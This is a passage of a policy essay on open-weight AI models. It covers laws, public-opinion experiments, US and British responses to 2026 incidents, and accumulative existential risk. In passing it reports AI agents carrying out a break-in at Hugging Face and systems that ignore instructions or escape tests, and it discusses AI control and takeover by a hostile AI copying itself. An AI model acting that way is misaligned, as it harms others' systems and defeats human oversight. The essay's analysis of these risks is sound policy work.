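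These laws mainly require companies to explain their practices. That could expose a careless release, but the revenue threshold may exempt some of the start-ups that publish strong open models. The developers may also be in China, where an American state would find it hard to collect a fine.

China's main rules on generative AI, from 2023, cover services built on both open and closed models. Özcan and colleagues say the rules deal mostly with content, intellectual property and users' rights, and less with the dangers of advanced systems. According to The Next Web, Graham Webster of Stanford similarly says that Chinese rules are aimed more at political content and social stability than at catastrophic hacking or biological attacks. The rules apply to services for the public in China, so they do little to restrain a foreigner who runs a Chinese model at home. The export controls that Beijing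 proposed in October could keep some future models from being published, but would not affect models people already have.

Governments can also set conditions on the AI models they buy. In the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*, Saad Hossain, who led the tampering tests, says public bodies relying on AI for healthcare or fraud detection need more rigorous evidence before they choose a model. Requiring that evidence would protect the public from a hospital or benefits office carelessly using a weak model, but it would not affect criminals.

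### Laws against what people do with a model

Fraud, blackmail and breaking into computers are crimes whatever software the offender uses, so ordinary criminal law covers people who commit them with downloaded models, including those stripped of safeguards. Offenders are hard to catch because no provider sees what they do and many fraudsters work from countries that will not extradite them.

Some newer laws regulate what models produce. The US Take It Down Act, passed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic fakes. Websites must remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim. The law gives victims a remedy even when nobody can tell which model made the image, and it leaves people free to use image models for other purposes. The burden falls mostly on websites, which may remove lawful images to be safe.

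A law can also ban possession of a particular kind of model. In February 2025 the British government introduced a bill to make it a crime to possess, create or distribute AI tools designed to make child sexual abuse images. A possession ban covers copies that people downloaded years earlier. Those copies would still exist, but police who find one on a suspect's computer can act without first proving that the suspect used it. Such a ban is easiest to justify when a tool has no lawful use. Banning possession of all language models stripped of safeguards would criminalize novelists, security testers and people who dislike being refused, and police would have to search private computers to enforce the ban.

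## Whether present harms and extinction risk compete or connect

Laws, safety tests and police investigations take money and expert time, so people who want to help today's victims may have to compete with people who want to prevent extinction. How much they compete is partly a factual question. If warnings about extinction make the public care less about fraud and abuse, they do some damage even when they are right. If governments respond well to small disasters, today's harms could help people prepare for larger ones. If enough small disasters could bring down civilisation, people who work on present harms are already reducing existential risk.

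### Public concern

*Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 Nature editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee has called such fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from cyberattacks, terrorist content and child sexual exploitation material.

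Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about existential risk distracts people from AI's present harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first and third included only Americans, and the second was half American and half British. Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI threatening human existence. Others read about present harms or AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in tone.

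Participants then rated various harms. The extinction headlines raised their rating of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The table shows how the same headlines changed their ratings of present harms.

| Rating of present harms | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI can cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| They are likely within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
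| They would have a large impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the fall of 0.42 points suggests distraction. It narrowly missed statistical significance after the researchers corrected for the number of hypotheses they were testing, and it disappeared in the larger third experiment. The only change in the table that was clearly significant after that correction was the rise of 0.18, which suggests the opposite. Whatever they had read, participants thought AI more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

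This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about present harms. Years of alarming coverage might have a different effect. People also didn't have to choose between dangers, since they could rate every one nine out of ten.

### Budgets and legislative time

A minister who can pass only one AI bill does have to choose between present harms and extinction risk. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, says that the experiments are evidence against the idea that extinction risk distracts individuals from present harms, but that they do not settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites other researchers who think that influential policy agendas can hide well-documented harms. Hadley makes a similar complaint about how leaders use their time and how donors spend their money, and a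 survey of the public cannot show whether he is right.

Spending figures could show whether present harms and extinction risk compete for money, but governments don't always budget for them separately. Britain's latest budget provided £500 million for testing advanced AI, for cyber defences that use AI, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, in addition to £200 million from an earlier spending review, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Testing could reduce the risk of extinction as well as ordinary hacking, so nobody could split the £700 million neatly between the two.

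It also matters whether critics count shares of spending or amounts. A government might spend £90 million on AI fraud and abuse and £10 million on extinction risk, then become alarmed and raise those sums to £130 million and £70 million. The share for present harms would fall from 90 to 65 percent, but the people working on them would have 44 percent more money. Hadley would have a much stronger case if the £90 million had shrunk.

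Fear of extreme risks can lead to work that helps with present harms, and Britain's AI Security Institute is one example. The government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, when ministers were talking about losing control of AI. In 2025 the government renamed it and added a team on criminal misuse. The institute now produces some of the best public measurements of how well open models can hack. This is a single case that may not apply elsewhere, and some of the institute's experts might otherwise have worked on fraud.

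Researchers could look in the autumn of 2026 for evidence that attention to extinction risk is crowding out work on present harms. Kapoor and Narayanan noted in September that warnings about existential risk were increasingly reaching the public. Hadley's complaint would have solid support if grants, police posts and parliamentary hearings on AI fraud and sexual abuse fell over the following year while those on extinction rose.

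### The American response to the incidents of 2026

Alexander expects governments to neglect predicted disasters and overreact to real ones. But the US government made modest preparations for one danger in advance. President Trump's executive order of June 2 followed concern over the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models* (2026). Under the order, developers may give officials access to their strongest models up to 30 days before release, down from 90 in the original draft. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) says the order does not authorise a compulsory licence for publishing a model.

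The review rules that followed at first left out open models. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the version that AI companies saw on August 4 said explicitly that it did not restrict open models already released. Officials reportedly decided later that month to include the strongest open models. As of October 13 the government had not published the rules, and outsiders still did not know which models they covered, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

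Trump's tone has changed more than his policy. On September 13, after the summer's break-in at Hugging Face, he played down the need to check AI development and said he did not want to lose America's lead over China (ABC11, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). About two weeks later, he said AI executives had signed a voluntary accord to police themselves. On October 4, he created a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force" (ABC News, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal*, 2026), but he did not say what powers it would have (The News International, *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*, 2026).

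After October's wave of software flaws, Trump sounded more willing to regulate. He told CBS's *60 Minutes* that the dangers were manageable and that he did not mind guardrails, according to Reuters's *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026). He also offered to work with Democrats on safeguards, but 凤凰网's *特朗普称AI风险可控 不介意设监管护栏但不愿落后中国* (2026) says it was still unclear which measures he would accept. On November 19 he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (November 2026).

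### The British response

On November 26 a cyberattack hit Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays the state pension and most working-age benefits. Officials took its online services down as a precaution, but payments continued. Four days later Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that the attackers had used AI tools. He also said there had been more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

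If so, November had more than six times as many as the average month before it. Part of the increase could come from investigators looking harder for signs of AI. Martin (2026) reports in *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* that the government has not explained what AI did in the attack on the department, named a suspect or said which agency concluded that the attack was AI-enabled.

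Burnham ordered an investigation and a review of every department's defences. He also promised to pass a bill that would require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The bill does not yet cover government departments, so ministers will add a commitment to review whether it should. Burnham also wants the G20 countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and he admitted that the world could not wait for the group's summit in November 2027. He based this appeal mainly on a letter from the AI Security Institute about AI that improves itself, not on the attack.

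| Government response | Main reason | Effect on open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| American review of new models | Mythos, a closed model | Exempt at first; officials later reportedly included the strongest |
| American task force | AI in general | None announced |
| American limits on Chinese models | Competition and distillation | Bans on government purchases, but no general ban |
| British cyber defences | Attacks on public services | None, but they also protect against attackers who use open models |
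| Proposed G20 agreement | Loss of control over AI | No specific rule proposed |

The entry on Chinese models draws on Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*.

Half of Alexander's prediction has therefore come true. Limited harms got governments' attention, and although the summer's incidents did little damage, Kapoor and Narayanan describe the public reaction as fierce. But nobody has panicked and banned open models. This does not refute him, because no government has publicly blamed an open model for a major attack. OpenAI's own agents carried out the Hugging Face break-in, and the model behind the British attack is unknown. The software industry still seems to think restrictions are possible. In December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged American lawmakers to preserve access to open models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to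 preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

Attention does not guarantee timely action. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre says the recent AI-assisted attacks exploited familiar weaknesses, which organisations could have fixed earlier. In January the government admitted that its approach to its own cybersecurity had failed, and it has repeatedly delayed a plan to protect the wider economy. Ministers responded to the November attack within days, but replacing old computer systems will take years. If a limited biological attack led to the same quick announcements and slow repairs, it would be a much less useful early warning than Alexander hopes.

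### How small harms could add up

Most accounts of AI ending humanity involve a single decisive event, such as a superintelligent system seizing power. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024) describes a slower route, which she calls accumulative. In this scenario, many smaller harms weaken the systems society depends on, until a shock that people could once have survived causes a permanent collapse.

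Her main example is set in 2040. Automation has destroyed nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, governments watch their citizens constantly, and fake videos have made people distrust almost everything they see. The collapse then happens in stages:

1. An AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents.
2. The blackouts crash financial markets that AI had already made unstable.
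3. People riot, and their distrust of official information makes it harder to restore order.
4. Small errors in AI systems grow worse in the turmoil and disrupt hospitals and communications.
5. Governments are too busy at home to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

Kasirzadeh does not single out open models. They could contribute to the cyberattack and the distrust in her example, but so far they fall well short of what it requires. Kimi K3 could attack a small, weakly defended network by itself, while the attack in her example shuts down power on three continents. CopyCop probably gained only a modest advantage from using a model stripped of safeguards.

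Whether harms accumulate depends on how fast people repair the damage. Suppose a country has 100 units of spare capacity, meaning money, trained staff and public trust. If attacks destroy 10 units a year and people restore 7, the country has 40 left after 20 years. It could have survived a shock that destroyed 50 units at the start, but the same shock would now overwhelm it. If people restored all 10 units each year, the attacks could go on for a century without weakening the country. This invented example shows why a growing number of attacks is not enough to prove Kasirzadeh's point. Damage may already be accumulating in software, since people are finding flaws faster than developers can repair them.

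One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity or its prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected, and cites Covid as a local crisis that soon disrupted life everywhere. Greater connection explains how a collapse could spread, but not why it would be permanent. Covid reached almost every country, yet most economies recovered within a few years.

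A better reply is that a global collapse would leave nobody outside it to send food, machines and teachers, as people elsewhere can after a regional collapse. Even then, the survivors would have centuries to rebuild and would inherit books and tools that earlier societies lacked. The accumulative route is therefore possible, but the claim that the collapse would be permanent needs much more support than the example provides.

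Kasirzadeh also considers the objection that nobody could track so many interacting harms. She thinks their complexity is a reason to build better monitoring, but accepts that researchers don't yet know which signals would show that a society was close to collapse.

*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) makes the more cautious claim that present AI harms can make other existential risks worse. For instance, disinformation might make it harder for governments to defuse a nuclear crisis. If the chance of a nuclear war ending humanity this century were 1 in 1,000, and disinformation raised it by a tenth, the extra risk would be 1 in 10,000, equivalent to 820,000 deaths among people alive now. Nobody has measured such an effect, and it could be zero. But this link between present harms and extinction is easier to believe than a collapse caused by AI alone, because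 AI would only have to make an existing danger slightly worse.

### Measures that serve both aims

People who disagree about the questions above still have reason to support stronger cyber defence. It protects hospitals and pension offices from criminals now, and would make it harder for a hostile AI to break into computers, copy itself and acquire money. But it does little to stop fraudsters from persuading people to transfer their savings.

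Incident reporting also has two uses. A hospital that reports an attack within a day can help others block the same method. Reports from AI companies can reveal systems that ignore instructions or escape from tests. Under Burnham's proposed agreement, developers would report incidents quickly. If the reports also named the model involved, governments could tell whether open models were behind a rise in attacks before deciding to restrict them.

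Kapoor and Narayanan recommend investing in AI control, meaning security measures that limit what AI agents can do even if they misbehave. They think that known methods would have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, but that researchers will need better ones as agents improve. A company that uses these methods protects other people's computers today and reduces the risk of losing control of a more capable system. The methods don't help with stripped models, since a criminal who wants an agent to attack people has no reason to restrain it.

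### Where the aims pull apart

The sharpest conflict is over how many people should control advanced AI. Kasirzadeh thinks the risk of a decisive takeover calls for central control, with international monitoring and strict rules for developers, as with nuclear weapons. She thinks accumulating harms call for many separate bodies that each watch one part of society and share what they find. She proposes combining the two approaches, with central oversight of the most advanced AI and dispersed monitoring of everything else.

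Combining them may be difficult, because central control can cause some of the harms that the other bodies are supposed to watch for. In her example, a handful of companies own most of the AI and inequality reaches record levels. If only three companies may build powerful models, inspectors have only three companies to check, but those companies and the governments that supervise them gain great power over everyone else. Alexander also worries about such power, which is one reason he hesitates to oppose open models.

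The United States has already moved a little in this direction. In July the Trump administration began deciding which organisations could use the newest closed models, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report, although a White House official denied that the administration approves releases. Axios reported that, during the government's 30-day review, companies would have to keep models in highly secure facilities, limit their own employees' access and log everyone who used them. These precautions would reduce the risk of theft or misuse, but the government has not published the rules, so outsiders cannot judge them.

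Tightly restricting closed models can also push people towards open models, which nobody controls. PYMNTS's *Trump AI Restrictions Spur Shift Toward Open-Source Models* (2026) says the administration's restrictions made companies more interested in open alternatives. Most of those companies probably mean no harm, but they create demand for capable open models that criminals can also download.

The aims also call for enforcement against different targets. Alexander thinks that people who download an open model can use it but cannot develop a better one, so an official worried mainly about AI takeover would inspect the leading laboratories, while one worried mainly about sexual abuse would inspect nudification services and the sites that host altered image models. Shutting down those services and sites could spare many victims without making a takeover any less likely.
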